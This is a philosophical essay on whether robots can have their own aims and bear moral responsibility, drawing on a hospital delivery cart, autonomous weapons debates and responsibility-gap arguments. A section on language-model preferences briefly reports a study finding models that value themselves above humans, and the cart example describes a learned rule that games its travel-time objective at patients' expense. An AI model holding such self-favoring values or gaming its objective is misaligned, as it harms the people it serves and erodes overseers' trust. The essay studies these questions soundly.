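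One difficulty is that bacteria also maintain themselves, and nobody thinks they govern themselves by values. The proposal also covers very few aims. Even if the cart's need for electricity were its own, delivering medicine would still be somebody else's aim. And some of people's most deeply held aims work against the upkeep of their bodies, as when a prisoner goes on hunger strike. The proposal may explain how a system can have a stake in anything, but personal autonomy requires more than that.

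### Values that somebody else installed

Philosophers who deny that robots are autonomous often point to an ability that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they can build it into later robots. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by granting the robot every such ability. They suppose that it is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and adopts those it finds best supported by reasons. They argue that the way it acquired its values might still prevent it from being autonomous.

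The idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who tells a story about two professors. Ann loves philosophy and works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is equally talented but has decided after years of reflection that she values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

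Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is compelled if the person cannot shed it and did not arrange that inability herself. He says the same of the values of a being that a devil creates with fixed values, even though the being had no earlier values for the devil to override.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in the same position. A robot can't do anything, even learn, without an objective. In reinforcement learning, for example, a machine learns by trial and error to increase a score, and a programmer writes the reward function that sets the score. This objective is compelled, because the robot seems unable to shed it. It also guides everything the robot learns later, so learning doesn't make the robot's values its own.

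One reply is that people don't choose their starting values either, because genes and upbringing shape those values. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that what matters is the kind of influence. They describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but grows uneasy about the killing and ends up as a peace activist. He was able to abandon the values he was raised with.

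This answer causes a problem for their argument. They follow Mele in holding that compulsion doesn't have to come from another agent, so it can't matter that engineers shaped the robot while evolution shaped us. A mother probably can't shed her love for her child and never arranged to have it, but few people would deny that the love is hers. The son differs from the robot only because he could revise his values, but Hakli and Mäkelä began by granting the robot the power to reflect on its values and adopt better ones. If the robot can use that power on its engineered values, it resembles the son. If it can't, it lacks an ability after all, and its history no longer decides the matter.

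Hakli and Mäkelä could respond that a robot's basic objective controls all its reflection, whereas a person has many drives that can check one another. That would be a good reason to deny autonomy to a machine with a single fixed objective, such as the cart, but it would not show that engineering rules out autonomy in every case. Yet in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they argue that robots cannot have the relevant autonomy because they are products of engineering. This is harder to defend than their more cautious claim of 2016.

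### Surprise, learning and choice of means

A machine can learn something, find its own way of doing a job and surprise its makers while serving someone else's aim. People may still take any of these as a sign that it has purposes of its own.

In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) describe several degrees of independence in learning. Some robots discover how to do a task that a programmer has set. Others also choose their task from a list. The most independent robots set their own tasks as they explore, but they still pursue a general goal that a programmer gave them, such as "be curious". A scientist whose employer tells her to study whatever interests her is in a similar position, except that she can decide to give up research.

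The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden identifies three aspects of control that make a system more autonomous: learning from experience, generating its own behavior, and being able to reflect on its own workings and modify them. Michael Wheeler, in a handbook chapter called *Autonomy*, illustrates self-generated order with a simulation of flocking birds. Each bird follows three simple rules about its speed and its distance from its neighbors, and the flock finds its way around obstacles although no one programmed its path. But the flock has no aim of its own, and Wheeler notes that such self-organization is not sufficient for autonomy. He also thinks Boden's three aspects together are not enough, because a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience.

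Unpredictability is also a poor sign that a robot has its own aims. A fair die is unpredictable but has no aims. Hooker holds that he could use a household robot's program to predict everything it would do and still treat it as an agent, provided that its reasons also explained its actions. We can often predict what an honest friend will do without thinking her less autonomous.

### Three refusals

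Disobedience doesn't by itself show that a robot has aims of its own, though it looks like stronger evidence because a machine that refuses an order seems to want something else. If the pharmacist tells the cart to take a drawer to the maternity ward and it stays where it is, with "trip declined" on its screen, the refusal could have any of three causes.

In one case, the cart does not carry out the pharmacist's order because its battery is below 20 percent and its maker has programmed it not to start a trip below that level.

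In another, the maker has updated the software so that the cart learns which trips to accept. The maternity ward's heavy fire doors cause long delays, and the software has found that declining those trips keeps total travel time down. Nobody wrote this rule or expected it. The cart has learned something, found its own means and surprised everyone, but it is still serving the aim that its maker gave it. (The maker has reason to regret how he specified that aim.)

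In the remaining case, the drawer contains penicillin and the patient's record lists an allergy to it. The cart withholds the drawer because the drug could harm her. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the cart is beginning to have an aim of its own or is following one more rule, to stop when the label and the record conflict.

An investigator could find out more by changing the circumstances. One test is whether the cart goes once the pharmacist shows that the allergy entry is a mistake. Another is whether it also holds back from dangers that nobody programmed it to look for. The investigator could also test whether it would protect patients if that made its rounds longer, and whether it could give up the travel-time rule after considering how the rule affects patients. A cart that passed all these tests would be responding to reasons, and the test about the rule is also relevant to Frankfurt's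 and Totschnig's theories. Hakli and Mäkelä would still ask whether somebody had installed the cart's concern for patients in a way that made it impossible for the cart to give up.

Asking the cart to explain its behavior is of limited help. Hooker imagines a household robot that neglects the dishes and, when he asks why, replies that its joints are rusting and its mechanic advised it to stay away from water. He thinks that if he can routinely talk with the robot in this way, he can rationally regard it as an agent. But a programmer can write a plausible explanation in advance, so an investigator has to check that the stated reason actually caused the refusal. If the robot still refuses after the mechanic has applied a rustproof coating, the rust was probably not the reason.

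### What current AI models seem to prefer

Unlike the cart, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state preferences and give reasons for them. Several research groups have tested whether those preferences are stable.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented the outcomes in pairs to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers so that a bias toward the first option would not distort the result.

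They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*), a measure of how strongly the model favors it, and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84 percent. When one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, the choices fit a single ranking.

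The rankings became more coherent in larger models. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also reported disturbing preferences, including some in which a model valued itself above human beings.

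A coherent ranking of options is only limited evidence that a robot has aims of its own, because the ranking may come from its maker. The hospital cart ranks its possible routes coherently, never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but only because its maker programmed it to rank them by estimated travel time.

The answers can also depend heavily on wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem in which the individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions 20 times. The models chose option B in 4.3 percent of answers to one version and 68.8 percent to the other. A researcher who tried only one wording could therefore have reported a strong preference that the other wording would have reversed. This doesn't prove that models have no preferences, since the study covers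 only one dilemma and framing affects people too.

The evidence for stable preferences is stronger in financial choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested how models choose among investments with varying expected returns and risks. The order of a model's preferences was relatively stable. Their strength was not, but changes in strength affected choices only when the model was nearly indifferent. The paper concludes that the evidence broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences, and warns that those preferences may not suit the tasks people delegate to them.

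Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model would work harder for something it preferred. They first repeated the ranking method with seven models, on outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. This outcome was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without being told which outcome was promised for each. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could detect the difference.

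| Prompts compared | How often the first prompt's entry won, without ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort, or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

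Telling a model to try hard improved its work considerably, but promising it an outcome it ranked highly made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates it or affects what it does elsewhere.

Their result is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals directly from a ranking, but it has limits. A good surgeon can have preferences about what the hospital does with the fee and still operate with the same care either way. Only one of the seven models was from OpenAI, a "mini" version, and none were from Anthropic. Preferences may also matter more in other kinds of behavior. Zhou and Ackerman report that an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that consequences can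 affect them, though Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose.

None of these experiments tested whether a model endorses its preferences or could revise them for its own reasons. Mazeika and colleagues altered a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly, and the change reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. This shows that people can revise a model's preferences, much as the dean's brainwashers revised Beth's values.

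## Deciding whether a robot can be morally responsible

Having its own aims isn't enough to make an agent deserve blame. A dog that steals a sausage is pursuing its own aim, but its owner would be foolish to hold it morally responsible for theft. The third of the six questions is whether the machine could be morally responsible for the act. The answer depends on what adults have that dogs lack, and whether a robot could have it too.

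*Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) lists some of the capacities that responsibility requires, including having values and being able to reason about them, revising one's plans, and being able to develop empathy. A responsible agent must also be vulnerable and know that it would lose something if it were injured or ceased to exist. Zárdai assumes that a machine with all these capacities would also be conscious, because several of them involve reflecting on how things feel.

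Zárdai's list does not include free will in the strongest sense. Some people think a robot can't be to blame because its program determines what it does. Zárdai answers with a thought experiment from Harry Frankfurt. Black is about to shoot Jones, and scientists have secretly put a chip in Black's brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so he shoots Jones and the chip never activates. Black could not have avoided shooting Jones, but he still seems responsible. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. But if robots were excused because their actions are determined, people would be excused too if physical laws turned out to determine what brains do.

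### Moral rules and learning machines

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, gave two arguments against autonomous weapons that they meant to hold however good the technology became. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out one of them in numbered steps, roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
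2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

If this argument works, it applies to the hospital cart too. The argument would also rule out moral responsibility, because a moral agent must be able to act on moral reasons.

John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy both support the second premise. McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment relies on general principles at all. Suppose the hospital replaces the cart's travel-time rule with "urgent drawers first". One night the urgent drawer is for a patient who has just moved to another hospital, while a routine drawer holds painkillers for a dying man who has run out. An engineer could write an exception for that case, but another case that nobody had thought of would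 soon come up.

Zárdai describes a harder case, in which an American patrol in Afghanistan expected an ambush and saw a child tending livestock who kept looking toward them. He says the rules of war would have let the soldiers treat her as a combatant because she was gathering information, but they didn't shoot. Zárdai thinks compassion probably affected their reasoning, although a flat ban on killing children would have had the same result. The case suggests that people use more than rules to make moral judgments, but it does not show that rules could never produce the same judgments.

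The first premise is easier to attack. *Should we stop killer robots?* points out that Purves and colleagues spend little time defending it, and that machines can now learn principles from examples instead of having programmers write them. The post also suggests that engineers might one day copy a human brain in silicon. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also calls the picture of AI as rule-following outdated. It cites a proposal by the engineer Noah Goodall to train self-driving cars on recordings of crashes and near misses, with people scoring how morally acceptable each outcome was. Large language models now answer many moral questions for which nobody wrote a rule.

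A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is still a long list of numbers and instructions. Purves and colleagues rely here on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that such instructions could never reproduce the unspoken, intuitive knowledge people use to make decisions.

But "codifiable" can mean two things. If it means that somebody could write the principles down, McDowell and Dancy support the second premise, but the first is false, because a network can reach a judgment without anyone having stated the principles behind it. If it means that some computation could produce the right judgments, the first premise is true, but McDowell and Dancy no longer support the second. They were writing about principles that people can state, and a person's unstated judgment may depend on computation in her brain. Only Dreyfus's doubt would then support the second premise, and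 progress in learning systems has made that doubt harder to share.

So the argument doesn't show that learning systems are incapable of moral judgment. Purves and colleagues claimed that their conclusions, if correct, "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality", but their premises support much less than that. Still, a system to which the argument doesn't apply may lack moral judgment. It could match people's verdicts in every case it was trained on and fail badly in an unfamiliar one. Even if it never failed, it might not understand why those verdicts were right.

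### Right choices made for no reason

The other argument by Purves and colleagues allows that a machine might always choose correctly. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, retells the two cases it depends on. A racist soldier fights in a just war and obeys its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Purves and colleagues think deploying him would be wrong, probably because of his reasons, since his conduct is lawful. A sociopathic soldier feels nothing about killing and so, in their view, has no moral reasons for it. If deploying him is also wrong, they argue, then so is deploying a robot, which has no moral reasons either.

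This argument needs two premises: that robots can't act for reasons, and that it is wrong to let something kill if it can't.

Purves and Jenkins, joined by Skerker, defend the first premise again in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They hold that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that these probably require consciousness. Madock objects in a note that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though not humanlike ones. If he means only that something inside the machine explains its choice, even a thermostat has reasons. Purves and colleagues use "reasons" to mean considerations that the agent itself takes to count in favor of acting.

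The second premise has attracted more criticism. *Should we stop killer robots?* describes a hypothetical human soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes. A machine with no moral judgment picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would pick 150 more wrong targets than the machine, which is a lot to accept for the sake of better motives. Purves and colleagues accepted that machines might make fewer factual and practical mistakes. They presented their objection as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh.

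The premise also seems to count against some human soldiers. Skerker and colleagues admit that a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, we should welcome robots in their place. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable even to ordinary soldiers who will probably act for the right reason.

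Madock objects to the argument about reasons by imagining a war in which both countries keep their people at home and send only robots. Nobody dies, so the war must be permissible, but he thinks the argument would still forbid it. This isn't convincing, because Purves and colleagues object to machines that make life-and-death decisions, and robots that can only destroy other robots don't make such decisions.

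Skerker and colleagues argue from consent instead of motives. In their view, soldiers give up their right not to be killed only to other agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life, so a commander who sends a robot breaks this agreement even if the robot never makes a mistake. This argument avoids the comparison with badly motivated soldiers, because those soldiers can still understand the value of the lives they take. However, it works only if soldiers are party to such an agreement. The paper also leaves open whether the argument only explains people's aversion to such weapons or also justifies it.

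In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, Burri (2018) denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. She rejects four arguments for that view and gives one for developing the technology further. She wants to dispel this worry so that it doesn't distract from the more important issues autonomous weapons raise.

The cart example supports her claim. Putting the antibiotic last was a bad decision because the patient needed it sooner, and it would have been just as bad if the pharmacist had written the same order of stops by hand. If the software had put the antibiotic first, the decision would have been good.

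Burri can be right about this even if the machine isn't responsible for anything, because a decision can be good or bad even when whatever made it can't deserve praise or blame. When we blame a person, we usually want to know why she acted. A pharmacist who sent the drawer last out of spite would deserve far more blame than one who misread the label. There is no such difference to look for in the cart. So if Purves and colleagues are right that machines can't act for reasons, this counts against holding machines responsible, whether or not it counts against using them.

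### Punishment and suffering

The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that a morally responsible agent must be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward, and that punishment requires suffering. We could switch a robot off or frustrate its desires, but he doubts that it would suffer in a way that would trouble us if we later learned it was innocent. If he is right, a robot must be able to suffer to be morally responsible.

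Responsibility may not require a capacity to suffer. Suppose a brain injury has left a woman unable to feel pain or distress. She poisons her neighbor for his money, knowing what his death will mean to him and his family. Most people would still blame her, even though no punishment could make her suffer. She seems responsible because she understood what she was doing and why it was wrong.

The Gradient's essay keeps the connection between responsibility and punishment but doesn't require the robot to suffer. It proposes that engineers give robots "machine guilt". Such a robot could represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this would change how it rated its possible actions in future. It wouldn't need to feel anything. The essay predicts that robots working among people will need something like this, because people are too unpredictable for fixed rules and often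 correct one another through criticism.

According to the essay, two functions of blame are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could do wrong and acknowledge it, so blaming it would be appropriate. People could then disable or destroy the robot to express their condemnation. The essay accepts that this might not count as punishment, which by definition has to harm, and calls it "punishment*" instead. It could still teach the robot a lesson, deter others and show the victims that somebody took the wrong seriously.

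Suppose the cart has machine guilt and a nurse reprimands it for the late antibiotic. It records that it did wrong, rates the delay as serious and puts urgent drawers first from then on. This would be useful, but an email program does much the same when its user marks a message as spam, and nobody thinks the program deserves blame for letting the message through.

The essay's answer is that the robot must also be sensitive to moral considerations in its own field of work. A military robot, for example, would have to recognize that a person is innocent and treat this as a strong reason not to attack. But it could do that by subtracting a large number from a score, without understanding why innocence matters. Skerker and colleagues think that artificial agents can't understand the value of human life because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality. That may not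 be true of every possible machine, but it's a fair objection to a robot that can tell soldiers from civilians without understanding what either would lose by dying.

The essay also admits that designers could skip the punishment and have the robot correct itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. This suggests that the punishment was only a means of correction. The essay argues that if punishing such a robot seems pointless, we should question whether punishing people is justified. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who wants wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the robot deserves blame.

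Today's chatbots don't fully meet even the essay's standard. A chatbot may apologize when a user scolds it, but the scolding usually doesn't change its trained network, so it may do the same thing in the next conversation.

People's willingness to blame a robot also does not show that it is blameworthy. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which players had to find seven items to win, and a robot called Robovie judged the results. Every player succeeded, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 percent of the players held Robovie accountable to some degree, while none thought a vending machine could be accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the players were blaming the robot for something people had made it do.

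### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers count robots as moral agents without requiring consciousness or understanding. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders treat a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent counts as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A version of the cart that learned which trips to accept would probably qualify as a moral agent, since its choices can harm patients.

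In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), John Sullins sets a somewhat higher standard. He asks whether the robot is largely independent of its programmers and operators, whether we can make sense of its behavior by attributing good or bad intentions to it, and whether it behaves as if it understood a responsibility to someone else. A robot that looked after elderly people might meet all three conditions, and Sullins doesn't think it would have to be a person to count as a moral agent.

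The philosopher Deborah Johnson replies that computer systems can be moral entities but never moral agents. Tollon explains her reasons in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* Johnson accepts that machines contribute to outcomes, and that some also act on people's behalf, as when a trading program does the work of a stockbroker. But she argues that what a machine does always depends on the intentions of its designers and users. She and her co-authors compare a traffic light with an officer directing traffic. They argue that the two perform the same function but differ morally, and that treating them alike would reduce morality to function. Johnson and Merel Noorman reserve moral agency for beings that freely choose how to act.

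Tollon criticizes this appeal to freedom because Johnson assumes that human decisions are not determined, which many philosophers deny. Her account of machines therefore depends on settling a long-standing philosophical dispute. Tollon also doubts that "autonomous" is a good description of how these systems are developed, because engineers repeatedly take a machine out of service, fix it and restart it, and any intelligence it has is partly the engineers'.

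The criticism of Johnson's assumption about freedom seems right, but Johnson's conclusion doesn't need that assumption. The officer can see an ambulance coming, understand why it matters and explain afterwards why she stopped the other cars. These abilities distinguish her from the traffic light even if her decisions are as determined as the light's changes. The point about development is less of a problem for task autonomy, which starts only when the robot is activated. Tollon himself wants to keep autonomy and responsibility apart. He gives the example of a drone that flies without help but kills civilians because a person entered the wrong location.

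The disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is partly about words. They separate accountability from responsibility, so in their terms a system can be the source of an evil, and people may have to modify or remove it, even if it is not to blame. An investigator who called the cart a moral agent in their sense would mean that it can do harm and may need fixing, but she would still have to find out whether it could act on moral reasons. Sullins's conditions address that question more directly, but a programmer could script responsible behavior just as easily as a robot's explanation of itself.

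### Machines that could take the blame

Zárdai argues that militaries shouldn't deploy robots to make lethal decisions on their own, whether or not the robots have the humanlike capacities on his list. In his view, a robot without those capacities can't make the necessary moral judgments or be responsible for killing, so nobody should let it decide to kill. A robot with them, if engineers could build one, could be responsible, but it would also have values and something to lose, so creating it just to kill and be killed in war would be cruel and wrong.

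Madock sees a related problem but draws a different conclusion. If a robot could reason morally as well as a human, he argues, it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human. Robots are appealing partly because they can do dangerous work without anyone having to consider their interests. He therefore thinks deploying a fully responsible robot would be permissible but pointless, since it would be like sending a human soldier. "Pointless" is too strong, because the robot might still be faster or more accurate, but it would no longer be a way to fight without putting anyone at risk.

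The Gradient's essay proposes avoiding both problems by separating moral agency from the capacity to suffer. A robot with machine guilt but no pain, and with few aims beyond its work, would have little or no moral status, so people could send it into danger and still blame it. This works only if machine guilt is enough to make a robot blameworthy. If blame requires understanding what victims lose, and that understanding requires having something to lose, then a blameworthy robot would have something to lose too, and sending it into danger could wrong it.

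There are also reasons to want machines with moral judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgments. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, does not consider present autonomous weapons full ethical agents and warns that a truly autonomous one would be unpredictable and dangerous. Both positions can be right, because a machine that makes its own moral judgments may make bad ones.

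Zárdai's objection has less force in a hospital, where the cart does not come under fire. But if the cart had its own values and something to lose, the hospital could hardly justify owning it and making it work every night without asking whether it agreed. It would also be perverse to create such a being just to have someone to blame for late deliveries.

### What follows for the cart

The cart that delivered the antibiotic late has task autonomy but none of the capacities that responsibility seems to require. It didn't know that a patient was waiting, and it couldn't judge whether her illness mattered more than a short route. It is causally but not morally responsible for the delay. The hospital can reprogram or scrap it, and a nurse may get angry at it, but none of this holds the cart to account. If its maker programmed it to display an apology, the apology would come from the maker.

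More task autonomy would not change this, because the cart still could not understand what a late dose does to a patient. Anyone who claims that a more advanced robot shares the blame for a harm should be able to say which of the cart's missing capacities that robot has and how they tested for it.

It doesn't follow that a person must be to blame. The pharmacist and the maker may each have an excuse, since the pharmacist didn't choose the order of the stops and the maker had never heard of the patient.

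## Whether delegating a task excuses the people who delegated it

The pharmacist and the maker might both say they aren't to blame for the late antibiotic because the decision was no longer theirs once they handed it to a machine. Always accepting that excuse would let a hospital escape blame for any bad decision by buying a machine to make it, but never accepting it would mean blaming people for harms that no amount of care could have prevented.

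A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a harm that seems to call for blame, but blaming anyone would be unfair. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

We normally hold the operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that the manufacturer passes control of the machine to the operator by describing in the operating manual what to expect from it. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

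Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines learn. He imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, an elevator learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it can't predict any particular wait. It also can't remove every error in advance, because the elevator learns by trial and error.

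*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a much worse case, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft is working properly. It bombs them knowingly and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks it may be unfair to blame the programmers, since a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. It may also be unfair to blame the officer who launched the aircraft, because her orders influenced its choice without determining it. He doesn't think we can blame the aircraft, because we can't punish it.

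We can combine the two arguments as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When an autonomous machine causes a harm by its own choice, the people who made it and sent it out lacked that control or foresight.
3. So those people are not morally responsible for the harm.
4. The machine is not morally responsible for it either.
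5. So nobody is.

Matthias stops there. He considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he wants moral practice and the law to deal with the gap. Sparrow draws a further conclusion about war:

6. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon if, typically, nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 6 by appealing to respect. He thinks we treat our enemies like vermin if we kill them in a way that leaves nobody to answer for their deaths.

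### Whose choice was it?

The words "autonomous" and "its own choice" in premise 2 cause a problem for the argument. Sparrow says that an autonomous agent's actions come from the agent and reflect its own ends, which is why nobody else is responsible for them. This describes personal autonomy. But it would probably be appropriate to blame a machine with full personal autonomy, and then premise 4 would be false.

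If "autonomous" refers only to task autonomy, premise 4 is easy to accept, but Sparrow's reason for premise 2 no longer applies. The hospital cart chooses its route without help, but for a purpose its maker gave it. Someone who switched between the two senses could make every premise sound true without describing a single machine for which they are all true.

Sparrow suggests that some agents have enough autonomy that the people who sent them aren't responsible for what they do, but not enough to be responsible themselves. His example is child soldiers. They make real decisions, which their commanders don't fully control, but they don't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects military robots to become agents of this kind and remain so for the foreseeable future.

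Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument as incoherent because it treats the weapon as making real decisions but not being responsible for them. This rejection is too hasty, since children make decisions for which we don't hold them fully responsible.

A better reply accepts the middle region but denies that it excuses the people who use such agents. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But Simpson and Müller see no such gap when the Lord's Resistance Army abducts children, arms them and leads them into attacks. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings. A child's limited competence does not excuse an adult who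 gives the child a gun, just as a learner driver's does not excuse someone who gives her the car keys and lets her drive alone.

Military robots are more like the child soldiers than like Bulger's killers, because somebody has to build, arm and launch them. Sparrow could answer that an officer may be responsible for launching a robot without being responsible for everything it then does. That is true, but the officer's responsibility then depends on what she could have foreseen at launch. Any excuse she has must be that she couldn't have foreseen what the robot would do, whether or not it had aims of its own.

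### Harms that nobody predicted

One version of the argument avoids the double meaning by replacing premise 2 with the claim that the makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will do. This version requires only that the machine have task autonomy and an ability to learn, and it is close to what Matthias had in mind.

But people who can't predict a particular harm may still know that harm of that kind is likely. A man who throws bricks from a roof into a busy street doesn't know whom he will hit. Sparrow himself says that an artillery officer can't know where every shell will land, but accepts the risk when he orders his troops to fire and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. He grants that the same would hold for robots if their autonomy were just unpredictability, but objects that this treats "smart" weapons as if they were no different from "dumb" ones. If they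 are no different in this respect, the weapons may be less "smart" than advertised, but the officer would still be responsible for using them.

Matthias considers a similar reply based on statistics. He says that even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best possible performance, a given elevator may still make errors. That is true, but responsibility for a risk doesn't depend on a guarantee. In a note, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate matter. It seems more central, because the manufacturer controlled what it sold and what it told buyers.

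His example of Sony's robot dog AIBO is harder. He imagines an advanced version that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The maker may never have thought of galloping, but it should have realized that a robot that experiments with ways of moving around a family home might hit someone, and it could have limited the robot's speed.

There are some harms that nobody could reasonably foresee. Suppose a version of the hospital cart learned that it could get upstairs sooner by calling every lift at once, and the first time it did so, a patient on her way to emergency surgery found no lift free. If the maker had tested the software carefully, and the hospital had checked its records and found nothing strange, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, though the hospital could not use the same excuse if it happened again. The argument from unpredictability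 therefore holds in some cases, but far fewer than Matthias suggests. Such cases also occur outside robotics, since a new drug can have a side effect that no reasonable trial would have found.

Premise 1 also requires control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. An officer who can decide not to launch a weapon has some control over whether it kills. That control can't fully explain her responsibility, because parents could also have prevented their adult son's crimes by never having children. The officer is different because she sent the weapon to do something dangerous on her behalf and had a duty to consider what might go wrong.

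### Köhler's dog and his mechanic

People who delegate a task may have an excuse even for trouble they could foresee, if it was somebody else's doing. In *Responsible AI?*, Köhler (2020) holds that strong autonomy can deflect responsibility from one agent to another but weak autonomy can't. A strongly autonomous agent can choose its own objectives as well as the means of reaching them, while a weakly autonomous agent chooses only the means to an objective someone else sets.

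He gives an example of each. Smith hires a mechanic, Jones, to do the annual maintenance on his car. Jones doesn't do it, and a fault goes unnoticed. Jones is responsible for the missed fault, and Smith isn't. By contrast, Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbor's furniture and stands by while it does so. The dog decides how to tear up the sofa, but Jackson is responsible for the damage because he chose to have the furniture destroyed.

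Köhler thinks people can be responsible for what machines do because users, designers or manufacturers give the machines objectives and use them as instruments. In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), he allows that such an instrument may be an agent. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, represents the state of the board and makes moves that tend to bring about a win. On some theories of the mind, that is enough for it to have beliefs and goals. But it lacks what moral responsibility requires, as do animals and small children, and people can be responsible for how they use such agents. Köhler prefers this model to Sven Nyholm's proposal that we treat people and the machines they supervise as collaborators, because he doesn't think supervising something is enough to make it a partner in a joint action.

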